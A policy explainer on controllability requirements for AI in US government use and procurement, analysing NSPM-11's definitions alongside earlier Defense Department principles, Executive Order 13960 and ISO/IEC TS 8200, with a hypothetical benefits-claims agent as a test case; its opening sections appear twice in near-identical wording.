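# Controllability requirements for AI systems in government use and procurement

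## What does it mean for a government's AI system to be controllable?

Controllability requirements are rules that allow a government to buy or use an artificial intelligence (AI) system only if people can monitor and correct it. In the United States, they are mostly in presidential directives, budget-office memoranda, defense policy and contract terms, while the European Union has legislated its version. The Pentagon adopted an early form of the requirement in February 2020. The clearest American statement since then is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026. Documents in this field differ on what people must be able to do and who those people are, and in some of them "control" means power over a company rather than a machine.

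An agency that pays disability benefits might give part of the work to an AI agent. In their vocabulary of AI terms, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2022) define an agent as an automated entity that "takes actions to achieve its goals". In this example, the agent reads each application and the accompanying medical letters, looks up the applicant's earnings, and writes to the applicant when a document is missing. It grants the easy claims, refuses some others and passes the rest to a caseworker. A private company supplies the underlying model, and everything runs on servers that the agency rents.

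The agency must be able to see what the agent does. A caseworker who handles a complaint needs to know which documents the agent read and which rule it applied. Her manager needs to see the pattern across thousands of files, because a fault that is hard to recognize in one refusal may be obvious in the monthly refusal rate for one illness. The agency must also be able to change the eligibility rules when the legislature amends them, the point at which a claim goes to a human, and decisions that have already gone out. Finally, it must be able to stop a single payment, one class of claim or the whole agent. Applications keep arriving during a stop, so somebody has to take them over.

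### The definitions in NSPM-11

NSPM-11 covers the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role, so it would not apply to a benefits office. Its definitions are still the best place to start, and the claims agent is a fair test of them.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) includes a duty to assure that AI is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Each term has a definition. Reliability is a system's ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is its ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A claims agent is reliable if it handles ordinary claims correctly under normal conditions, and robust if it still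 performs well when a hospital changes the layout of its letters or a flood brings in ten times the usual number of applications. An engineer can measure both properties without considering who controls the system.

Controllability describes what people can do to the system. The White House defines it as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". For an agent that decides claims, "operation" covers what the agent does, such as the records it looks up and the letters it sends, and "outcomes" covers what then happens to claimants. An agency that counts approvals and refusals but keeps no record of how the agent reached them can monitor its outcomes but little of its operation.

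The half about correction is broad enough to include pausing the agent, reopening a refused claim, rewriting an instruction, going back to last month's version of the model, or cutting off access to the payment system. This breadth is useful because the memorandum has to cover translation software as well as drones, and no single remedy suits both. But it also means that much of what an agency would need to know is missing.

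The definition does not specify who or what must be able to monitor and correct the system. It could be the caseworker, a central technical team, the vendor's engineers or another piece of software. The definition also sets no time limit. If an auditor finds a batch of wrong refusals at the end of the quarter and the agency reopens them, the agency has monitored and corrected the system, but the claimants have gone three months without money. Nor does the definition specify what share of errors monitoring must catch or how quickly a stop must take effect. The White House has ordered officials to write standard testing methods, but the definition contains no benchmarks for them to use.

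A definition can include these elements, as one from car safety shows. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ISO 26262 standard ties controllability to avoiding a specified harm through "the timely reactions of the driver". The definition names a person and includes time, and the standard's four classes, C0 to C3, reflect how likely a driver is to avert the hazard. This works because a conventional car has one driver and a list of known hazards. The standard fits self-driving vehicles poorly, so the paper proposes replacing the driver's reaction with the vehicle's own fallback capability. AI agents in government raise the same difficulty, because when software decides claims overnight, it is hard to say who has the driver's role.

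Researchers on human-centered AI ask for more than NSPM-11 does. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) defines human controllability as people's ability to direct, oversee, intervene in and override what an AI system does, with operators having enough awareness of the situation and "the authority to make final decisions". A caseworker may have an override button but lack that authority in practice because her manager marks her down each time she uses it. The button would still count under NSPM-11's definition. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) criticizes existing descriptions of controllability for giving designers too little to work with, and adds that users should not have to watch the AI in detail or step in repeatedly. An agency gains little from an AI system if its caseworkers still have to reread every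 file.

The memorandum and its fact sheet also differ slightly. The memorandum requires agencies to assure that AI is *designed* to be controllable, while the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), refers to assuring that "fielded systems" are robust, steerable and controllable. A vendor can document good design before delivery, but whether a fielded system is controllable depends on things the vendor may never see, including how many people the agency assigns to the night shift.

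### What steerability adds

The White House memorandum defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". The word "internal" presumably distinguishes this from correction from outside. A steerable claims agent tends to make the right decision before anybody checks it. For a language model, "internal behavior" could mean the numerical parameters set in training, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, or its habits of response, and the memorandum does not specify which.

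There are two common ways to shape a model's behavior. Training changes the model's parameters, and for a commercial model the vendor usually does it. Instructions are text that the agency gives the model whenever it runs, such as a summary of the eligibility rules and an order to refer doubtful cases to a human. If instructions are enough to make a system steerable, the agency can change the system's behavior in an afternoon. If steering requires training, every policy change may need the vendor's help. Instructions are also more fragile, because the model processes them alongside all its other input, including whatever a claimant has typed into a form. NSPM-11 requires neither method, so an agency and a vendor could both call a system steerable and mean different things.

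The word "given" does not specify whose objectives count. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, interprets "controllable" as "steerable to the commander's intent" in his half of a joint commentary, Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. That is a natural reading for a military unit, but it does not help in a benefits office, where the statute is meant to pay everyone who qualifies, the agency head may want fewer fraudulent payments, and the vendor's usage policy serves other aims. Nguyen calls the standard precise, but it does not seem precise to me about whose objectives count.

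## What does it mean for a government's AI system to be controllable?

Controllability requirements allow a government to buy or use an artificial intelligence (AI) system only if people can monitor and correct it. In the United States, these requirements appear mostly in presidential directives, budget-office memoranda, defense policy and contract terms, while the European Union has legislated its version. The Pentagon adopted an early form in February 2020. The clearest American statement since then is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026. The documents differ on what people must be able to do and who those people are. Some use "control" to mean power over a company rather than over an AI system.

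In one hypothetical case, an agency that pays disability benefits gives part of the work to an AI agent. The AI vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines an agent as an automated entity that "takes actions to achieve its goals". The agency's agent reads each application and the accompanying medical letters, looks up the applicant's earnings, and writes to the applicant when a document is missing. It grants the easy claims, refuses some others and passes the rest to a caseworker. A private company supplies the underlying model, and everything runs on servers that the agency rents.

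The agency must first be able to see what its AI agent did. A caseworker who handles a complaint needs to know which documents the agent read and which rule it applied. Her manager needs to see the pattern across thousands of files, because a fault that looks like bad luck in one refusal may be obvious in the monthly refusal rate for one illness. The agency must also be able to change the eligibility rules when the legislature amends them, the point at which a claim goes to a human, and decisions that have already gone out. Finally, it must be able to stop a single payment, one class of claim or the whole agent, and have somebody take over the applications that keep arriving.

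### The definitions in NSPM-11

NSPM-11 covers the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role, so it would not ordinarily apply to a civilian benefits office. Its definitions are still the best starting point, and the claims agent is a fair case for testing them.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) includes a duty to assure that AI is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Reliability is defined as a system's ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as its ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A claims agent is reliable if it handles ordinary claims correctly, and robust if it still copes when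 a hospital changes the layout of its letters or a flood brings in ten times the usual number of applications. An engineer can measure both properties without knowing who has authority over the system.

Controllability describes what people can do to the system. The White House defines it as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and, where needed, to "take corrective action". "Operation" covers what the agent does along the way, such as looking up records and sending letters, while "outcomes" covers what then happens to claimants. An agency that counts approvals and refusals but keeps no record of how the agent reached them can monitor the system's outcomes but little of its operation.

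The correcting half is broad. It would cover pausing the agent, reopening a refused claim, rewriting an instruction, going back to last month's version of the model or cutting off access to the payment system. This breadth is useful because the memorandum has to fit both translation software and drones, and no single remedy suits both. But it also means the memorandum leaves out much of what an agency would need to know.

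The definition doesn't specify who must be able to monitor and correct the system. It could be the caseworker, a central technical team, the vendor's engineers or another piece of software. It also sets no time limit. If an auditor finds a batch of wrong refusals at the end of the quarter and the agency reopens them, the agency has monitored and corrected, even though the claimants have gone three months without money. The definition also doesn't specify what share of errors monitoring must catch or how quickly a stop must take effect. The White House has ordered officials to write standard testing methods, but the definition contains no thresholds for those tests to use.

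Other fields show that a definition can include these elements. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) explains that the car-safety standard ISO 26262 ties controllability to avoiding a specified harm through "the timely reactions of the driver". The definition names a person and includes time, and its four classes, C0 to C3, reflect how likely a driver is to avert the hazard. This works because a conventional car has one driver. The paper proposes extending the standard because autonomous vehicles strain it, with the system's own fallback capability replacing the driver's reaction. AI agents in government raise the same difficulty, because it is hard to say who fills the driver's role when software decides claims overnight.

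Researchers on human-centered AI require more of a controllable system than NSPM-11 does. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) defines human controllability to mean that people can direct, oversee, intervene in and override what an AI system does, and that operators have enough awareness of the situation and "the authority to make final decisions". A caseworker may lack that authority in practice if she has an override button but her manager marks her down each time she uses it. The button would still count as control under NSPM-11's definition. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that existing descriptions of controllability give designers too little to work with. It also says that users should not have to watch the AI in detail or intervene repeatedly. An agency gains little from an AI system if caseworkers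 still have to reread every file.

The memorandum also differs slightly from the White House fact sheet publicizing it. The memorandum requires agencies to assure that AI is *designed* to be controllable, while the fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), refers to "fielded systems" that are robust, steerable and controllable. A vendor can use documents to show good design before delivery, but whether a fielded system is controllable depends on things the vendor may never see, such as how many staff the agency assigns to the night shift.

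### What steerability adds

The White House memorandum defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". "Internal" presumably distinguishes this from correcting the system from outside. For example, a steerable claims agent tends to make the right decision before anyone checks it. The memorandum does not specify what counts as internal. For a language model, the phrase could cover the numerical parameters that training sets, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, or simply its habits of response.

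The choice matters because there are two common ways to shape a model's behavior. Training changes the model's parameters, and for a commercial model the vendor usually does it. Instructions are text that the agency gives the model whenever it runs, such as a summary of the eligibility rules and an order to refer doubtful cases to a human. If instructions are enough to make a system steerable, the agency can change the system's behavior in an afternoon, whereas if training is required, every policy change may need the vendor's help. But instructions are more fragile than training, because the model processes them alongside all its other input, including whatever a claimant has typed into a form. NSPM-11 prescribes neither method, so an agency and a vendor could both call a system steerable and mean different things.

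The word "given" does not specify whose objectives count. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency, interprets "controllable" as "steerable to the commander's intent" in his half of a joint commentary with Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. That reading is natural for a military unit but does not help in a benefits office, where the statute is meant to pay everyone who qualifies, the agency head may want fewer fraudulent payments, and the vendor's usage policy serves other aims. Nguyen calls the memorandum's standard precise, but it does not specify which of these objectives the system should follow.

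Governments sometimes spell out the objectives for AI models. In the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the White House (2025) declined to regulate how models behave in the private market but held that federal buyers must avoid models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The president set the objective and used the government's purchasing power to pursue it. The order shows that steering a model is partly political, because somebody has to decide what the model should be like.

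The claims agent could be steerable without being controllable. Suppose it follows the agency's instructions faithfully. If told to weigh a specialist's letter above a general practitioner's, it does so in every case. But it works through the night, keeps no log and sends each payment or refusal as soon as it decides. One evening an official types the income limit with a digit missing. Because the agent follows this instruction in every case, it has refused four thousand people by morning, and nobody can tell which ones.

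In the opposite case, the agency logs every step, holds each decision for a day and lets caseworkers halt the agent or overturn any refusal. But the model treats gaps in a person's work history as a sign of fraud, and rewording its instructions doesn't fix this. Every week, staff find the bad refusals and reverse them. This agent is controllable in NSPM-11's sense but poorly steerable. Claimants are protected for as long as the agency can pay enough people to keep correcting it.

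The two abilities support each other. Changing the instructions is one way to correct a system, and monitoring shows an agency whether the change worked. That may be why the White House asks for both. But a vendor's evidence for one doesn't establish the other. If a contract combines them into one requirement, the vendor has an incentive to prove only the one that is cheaper to prove.

### Earlier wordings: disengage, deactivate, supersede

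Earlier American texts were more specific about shutting systems down. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, proposed five ethical principles for military AI, the last of which was that systems should be "governable". The supporting document, *AI Principles*, describes a governable system as one that can detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and that allows for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if it shows "unintended escalatory or other behavior" once in use. The concern about escalation was specifically military, that a machine might push a confrontation further than its commanders wanted.

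The Pentagon adopted a reworded version of the principle four months later. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* says the department will design and engineer AI capabilities with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The new wording drops "human or automated" and "escalatory", and replaces "harm or disruption" with the broader "consequences". The board had explicitly allowed one machine to shut down another, which the adopted text still permits but no longer states. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, put the principle more simply in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, saying "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system that misbehaves.

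The 2020 principle is narrower and stricter than NSPM-11. It names a trigger, unintended behavior, and a definite remedy, switching the system off. It doesn't cover repairing the damage, so an agency could deactivate the claims agent and leave four thousand wrong refusals standing. NSPM-11's "corrective action" can cover those refusals, but it may not require an off switch, since an official might argue that rewriting an instruction was correction enough. Nguyen writes that AI under the memorandum must be "severable the moment it goes wrong", which is close to the 2020 principle, but the memorandum's definition has no such words. Shanahan himself told Breaking Defense that he did not see NSPM-11 as "a dramatic break" and that it emphasized the right things about testing, steerability and controllability. He is right about the subject matter, but NSPM-11 leaves out the most concrete part of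 the 2020 principle, which is deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The early text for civilian agencies is Executive Order 13960 of 3 December 2020, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2020). It would cover the claims agent because it applies to AI that agencies build, buy or use to carry out their missions. It excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems, and AI inside ordinary commercial products such as word processors. Its principle on monitoring calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI applications whose performance or outcomes do not fit their intended use or the order itself. "Supersede" is a useful addition because the claims office could keep the agent running and let a caseworker's decision replace the agent's.

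That principle says agencies "shall" test their AI applications regularly, but that mechanisms for switching AI off "should" exist. In legal drafting, "shall" is normally a command, while "should" is often only a recommendation. Other parts of the order add requirements missing from NSPM-11's definition. Agencies must define and assign human roles and responsibilities, make the operation and outcomes of AI sufficiently understandable, and monitor, audit and document compliance with their safeguards. They must also list their AI uses each year, with exceptions for sensitive ones, and, within 120 days of finishing the list, plan to make each nonconforming application conform or retire it. The order has no single definition of controllability, but a benefits agency that followed all of it would know more about who must do what than one that had only NSPM-11's one-sentence definition.

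The technical standards give the most detail on how control works. The 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary uses "autonomous" only for a system that can modify its own intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. By that definition, the claims agent that runs unattended all night is only automated. The opposite term, "heteronomous", describes a system that operates under outside constraint.

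The same vocabulary defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, adopts that definition and also defines the verb "control". To control is to monitor output, "compare with expected output", and take corrective action when the two do not match. The White House's NSPM-11 also includes monitoring and correction, but it omits the comparison. Under TS 8200 a controller acts when output departs from something stated beforehand, while under NSPM-11 the controller acts "as needed" and someone must decide when action is needed.

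TS 8200 sets two conditions for controllability. The system must represent its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must be able to accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. For the claims agent, the first condition requires a live record of what it is working on and under which rules. The second requires points where an instruction takes effect, which ISO/IEC call control points and which can be a software function or a physical switch. A stop button that freezes the screen while payments continue in the background fails the second condition. ISO/IEC call the worst case the "out of control state", in which a system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, perhaps because a connection has dropped. They also class uncertain states as unsafe, so on this view an agency that does not know what its agent is doing should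 assume that something is wrong.

TS 8200 treats a controllable AI system as two systems joined together, one that does the AI work and one that makes control possible. An agency might therefore buy the model from a vendor but build the logs, the holding period and the stop mechanism itself, a possibility that the definitions in NSPM-11 obscure. The specification also accounts for the resources that control requires, including staff and time for a handover. It includes methods for testing whether control works, with separate clauses on functional and non-functional tests.

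The ISO/IEC specification defines a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent", so the controller need not be a person. It calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which means assigning people to watch a system and giving them the power to override or stop it. A system can be controllable without human oversight, since an agency can install every control point in the specification and assign nobody to use them.

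### Control over the machine, the vendor and the supply chain

So far this section has discussed people's control over a machine, but the same memorandum also covers the government's control over the companies that sell it AI. The White House text requires agencies to ensure that no commercial entity or adversary can prevent the use of a mission AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Nguyen sums this up as "no 'kill switches'". Controlling a machine seems to require a kill switch, so the difference is who can use it. If the benefits agency can halt the agent, it has control over the machine. If the vendor can halt it, people can still stop the machine, but the agency may be unable to rely on the service.

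These two kinds of control can conflict. Suppose the vendor discovers that its latest model misreads a common medical abbreviation. The quickest fix is for the vendor to withdraw the model at once, but a strict ban on vendor interference would make it ask first. Yet a vendor that can update the model freely can change how the agency treats claimants without any official having decided on the change. Nguyen and Horowitz connect the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which Nguyen reduces to the questions of who controls a deployed system and what that system may lawfully do.

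National control over the supply chain is wider still, and addresses the fear that a country may be unable to obtain or run AI at all. The White House wants a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict", and criticizes earlier administrations for allowing dependence on single vendors. Its definition of the "AI technology stack" ranges from chips, servers and cloud services to data, models and finished applications. Nguyen writes that US national security agencies run on infrastructure they do not own and are among the largest customers of a technology they "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". NSPM-11 calls for bringing in several rival suppliers quickly so that the government does not depend on any one of them.

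A government can have any one of these without the others. The benefits agency could run an open model on its own servers so that no vendor could shut it off, but its caseworkers might still be unable to see why the agent refuses people, and the agency would still depend on imported chips. Or it could rent a model with excellent logs and override tools from a foreign company whose government might cut off the service next year. Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk of a cutoff but makes oversight harder, because staff have to learn how several different models fail.

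### The instruments, and whom they can bind

Controllability requirements come in several legal forms, and even a strictly worded requirement may bind nobody if its legal form is weak. The table lists the American forms in rough order of legal force. Most governments have similar ones.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Agencies, companies and individuals; it can also create rights that courts enforce |
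| Executive order | The president | Executive agencies and their officials; companies mostly through contracts |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | The same officials, with much the same force; part of it may be secret |
| Budget-office memo | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff | Mainly civilian agencies |
| Department directive | The head of a department or a deputy | That department's own staff, including military personnel |
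| Procurement regulation | The officials who write the federal purchasing rules | Contracting officers, and vendors through the clauses that officers must insert |
| Contract clause | The agency and the vendor, by agreement | Those two parties; a subcontractor only if its own contract repeats the term |
| Guidance or technical standard | Agencies or standards bodies | Nobody by itself, unless a rule or contract makes it a condition |

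In practice, controllability requirements pass from statutes and presidential directives to agency policy and then to contracts. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress told OMB to write guidance for agencies. A later statute, in a note to the US Code reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, requires OMB's director to "consider" the principles of Executive Order 13960 in that guidance. The director must therefore take into account the order's language on disengaging and deactivating AI, but need not copy it. NSPM-11 similarly instructs the Secretary of War to update a department directive, and it calls for protection against vendors "through contractual clauses or other means". A presidential definition of controllability does not by itself oblige a vendor to keep a log, but a contracting officer can write that obligation into the contract.

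TS 8200, a technical specification that ISO and IEC published in April 2024 and sell for 159 Swiss francs, also does not bind agencies on its own. Executive Order 13960 does tell civilian agencies to continue using voluntary consensus standards where these are available and practicable. If the benefits agency wrote the two conditions into its contract, the vendor would have to deliver a system that shows its state and follows instructions. If the contract allowed, the agency could withhold payment until the system passed a test of both.

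Presidential instruments are also easy to undo. NSPM-11 rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's equivalent, in a single sentence. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists President Biden's main AI order of 2023 as defunct. Executive Order 13960 has lasted longer. Trump signed it in his first term, and his 2025 order on "woke AI" still builds on it.

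Outsiders cannot enforce either that order or NSPM-11, because both end with the standard clause that they create no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States". If the agent wrongly refuses a woman's claim, she cannot sue the agency for failing to keep an off switch. She would have to rely on the benefits statute or another law that gives her a right to a proper decision.

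## What does the US national security memorandum require of agency heads?

President Trump addressed NSPM-11 to fifteen officials, including the Secretary of War, the Attorney General and the directors of the FBI and the CIA. It imposes duties on what the White House calls the "national security enterprise", which includes every agency that uses national security systems. These are the government's information systems for intelligence, cryptology, military command and weapons, which it governs separately from civilian systems. Departments that are mostly civilian, such as the Treasury, also run some national security systems, so the memorandum applies to them too.

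Only one sentence in the memorandum requires agencies to adopt controllable AI. Most of the rest orders officials to write policies, buy AI faster or end contracts with certain companies. What the controllability requirement means in practice depends largely on how officials carry out those orders.

### Assurance and accountability

The four "pillars" of Section 2 are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the first two, agencies must make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay" and adapt commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers. They may customize AI or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

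The assurance pillar, in section 2(c), requires "all AI technologies adopted" to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable by design, and to comply with law, policy and guidance in use. This covers translation tools as well as targeting systems. But the sentence gives no date and doesn't require any official to certify a system or any agency to keep records. Agency heads therefore have to decide what counts as evidence of controllable design, and could accept a vendor's own design document.

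Section 2(c) also contains the ban on vendor interference and orders test and evaluation, meaning the testing, evaluation, verification and validation that agencies do before and during a system's use. The testing must assure "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability". Of the four design properties, only reliability is on that list. The drafters probably borrowed most of the list from information security, where confidentiality, integrity and availability are the standard goals, and did not mean to exempt the other three properties from testing. Even so, an agency could test for everything on the list without testing whether it can stop the system.

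Under section 2(d) of the memorandum, commanders, directors and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for ensuring that their people, whatever their rank, meet "these obligations". The phrase most naturally refers to the requirements listed earlier in 2(d). These bar the enterprise from building or using AI for censorship, for spreading ideological bias or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and require that AI use respect civil liberties, the Constitution and the laws protecting Americans' privacy. This responsibility does not expressly extend to controllability, which is covered in 2(c).

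Suppose an intelligence agency uses AI to rank travelers for questioning. Under 2(d), the agency head is accountable if the system unlawfully singles out people for their political opinions. If analysts cannot stop the system or trace its rankings, the agency has not met 2(c), but the memorandum does not expressly make the head accountable for that failure.

The gap is smaller in practice than in the memorandum's text. Department heads answer to the president for all of their department's work, and section 3 separately orders agency heads to align their policies with the whole memorandum. The 2(d) obligations also indirectly require some controllability, because a director cannot ensure that a surveillance tool's collection is lawful without seeing what it collects. An explicit statement would still have helped where several offices share a system and each can plausibly claim that another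 was monitoring it.

The surveillance rule also has a weakness, because it forbids only what is already unauthorized or unlawful. Nguyen points out that the memorandum does not specify who decides what is lawful, and that it could be the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress.

### The follow-up policy

Section 3 is supposed to turn these principles into working rules. The White House ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the director of OMB 90 days to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems. The policy must include implementation and reporting requirements. It should also be consistent, "to the extent appropriate," with the rules for other federal systems, such as OMB's memorandum M-25-21, which governs AI in civilian agencies. If the committee follows that instruction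 closely, intelligence and military users will face requirements similar to the civilian ones for risky AI, but the qualifier lets the committee depart from them.

A week after NSPM-11, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established the committee with four members: the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence, the director of OMB and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), each acting through a senior deputy or technology official. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. Agencies that own or operate national security systems "shall comply with all directives and complementary standards" from the committee. An AI policy issued as a directive would therefore bind them, but NSPM-11 calls only for "an appropriate policy" and does not specify its form.

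Under NSPM-12, the committee can also order an agency head to take "any lawful action" in operating a system to protect it from an information security threat. The NSA's director has a similar emergency power. Either could presumably order an agency to disconnect an AI system that a foreign government had hijacked. It is less clear that they could do so if the system was secure but gave its users bad advice, because the power depends on a threat, vulnerability or risk to information security.

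NSPM-11 also leaves a gap on technical malfunctions. It defines "AI incident response" to include detecting, fixing and recovering from them as well as from attacks, but no duty in the public text uses the term. The drafters may have intended it for the follow-up policy or for the classified annex, which was also due within 90 days. The White House does not name the official who must issue the annex, and the public cannot see whether it adds controllability requirements or makes exceptions to them.

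Once officials have issued this guidance, the Secretary of War and the other agency heads must update all relevant policies to match the memorandum and review them every year. This is probably the agency heads' most important duty on controllability, since it recurs and covers section 2(c) along with the rest of the memorandum. But the first update has no deadline of its own and follows "the issuance of the guidance", so if the governance policy is late, every agency has a reason to delay its update.

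### Ending contracts, and the exceptions

The memorandum's only express sanction is against companies. Agency heads must, "to the maximum extent permissible by law", direct the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. This includes contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. The Secretary of War is responsible for the Pentagon's systems, the Director of National Intelligence for those of the intelligence community, and other agency heads for their own national security systems.

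The White House allows termination either "for default" or "for convenience". In US government contracting, the government can terminate for default when a contractor fails to perform, and can charge the contractor for the extra cost of a replacement. It can terminate for convenience when ending the contract suits its interests, even if the contractor is not at fault, but it normally pays for work already done. An agency that could not prove a breach might therefore still be able to end the contract.

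It is unclear exactly what a company must do to act inconsistently with section 2 and trigger the duty, because that section mostly instructs agencies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), takes the target to be AI companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products". That fits the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but the termination clause does not contain those words. The clause would apply equally to a vendor that kept supplying systems nobody could monitor or correct, since section 2 includes controllability. It does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, whether conduct toward private customers counts, or whether the company gets a hearing first. One badly designed product would probably not be enough, so an agency would have to use the ordinary remedies in its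 contract.

Agency heads may set up a process for granting waivers, which are recorded decisions to keep a contract they would otherwise have to end. A waiver lasts at most one year, and the agency's relationship with the company must be "necessary to responsibly steward United States national security". Possible grounds include urgent operations, test and evaluation, and sharing intelligence about threats. For example, an agency could keep testing a model from a company it was otherwise cutting off. The agency head must report each waiver in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days, and cannot delegate the report. The memorandum neither allows nor forbids renewal after the first year, and does not require agencies to tell Congress or the public about waivers.

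### Research, risk strategy and test methods

In section 5, the White House directs agencies to prioritize research on technologies that "enable AI reliability, robustness, steerability, and controllability". Agencies must buy only AI that is designed to be controllable while also funding research on how to make AI controllable. This is reasonable if controllability is a matter of degree, but it makes the lack of a threshold in section 2(c) more serious, because agency heads have no stated way to tell whether today's methods are good enough for a given mission.

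Two other documents could supply an answer. One is a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with guidance setting "baseline AI security practices", which the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA's director must write. However, its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical AI systems, which officials could do without making any system easier to correct.

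The other is a set of standard methods for test and evaluation, including for "conformity verification". If that phrase covers conformity with section 2(c), the thresholds missing from the definition of controllability would naturally belong in these methods. Nguyen says that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". He sees the test methods, a dedicated test range and independent evaluation as the government's way of learning to trust AI it did not build.

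### Deadlines and public evidence

The memorandum sets eleven tasks with deadlines. The 90-day tasks were due on 3 September 2026 and the 120-day tasks on 3 October. The last column of the table gives the public evidence of completion as of early December 2026.

| Duty | Responsible official | Deadline | Public evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War | 3 September | Web and news searches up to 2 December found no report of a reissue |
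| Issue an AI governance policy for national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; OMB director | 3 September | None found in a limited search |
| Issue a classified annex | Not named | 3 September | None found in a limited search |
| Write a roadmap for computing resources, including a test range | President's science adviser; OMB director | 3 September | Not checked |
| Revise procurement to bring in models from several vendors quickly | Secretary of War; Director of National Intelligence; heads of agencies with intelligence units | 3 October | Not checked |
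| Form security partnerships with AI companies | Secretaries of War and Energy; Director of National Intelligence; NSA director | 3 October | Not checked |
| Start shared exchanges of data and models | The same four officials | 3 October | Not checked |
| Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | 3 October | Not checked |
| Develop and run an AI training curriculum | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of War | 3 October | Not checked |
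| Write the joint risk strategy and baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of War; NSA director | 3 October | Not checked |
| Submit standard test and evaluation methods | Secretary of War, through the NSA director; Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | None found in a limited search |

A product may exist even if there is no public evidence of it. The annex is meant to be secret, and the governance policy could be restricted too. The October date for the test methods is for submission to White House reviewers, with publication only "where appropriate", so they could have been submitted on time without being published. The weapons directive is the easiest to track because the current version is public. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still called the directive's update pending in late July,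 about six weeks before the deadline.

### What the Biden memorandum required

NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and its "associated guidance". President Joe Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, and it gave agency heads a more direct duty. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required them to "monitor, assess, and mitigate" the risks that arose directly when their agency built or used AI. It listed nine kinds of risk, including physical harm, poor performance and operators who do not understand a system's limits. This duty is close to the later definition of controllability, but NSM-25 required a named official to do the monitoring and mitigating.

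The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), a companion to NSM-25, contained the detailed rules. It prohibited some uses of AI and set twelve minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, a term with a separate definition for national security. NSPM-11 does not mention the framework by name, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it, because officials wrote the framework to carry out NSM-25.

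| Subject | 2024 framework | Public text of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No tracking of people solely for exercising their rights; no inferring religion or political identity from biometrics alone | No unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
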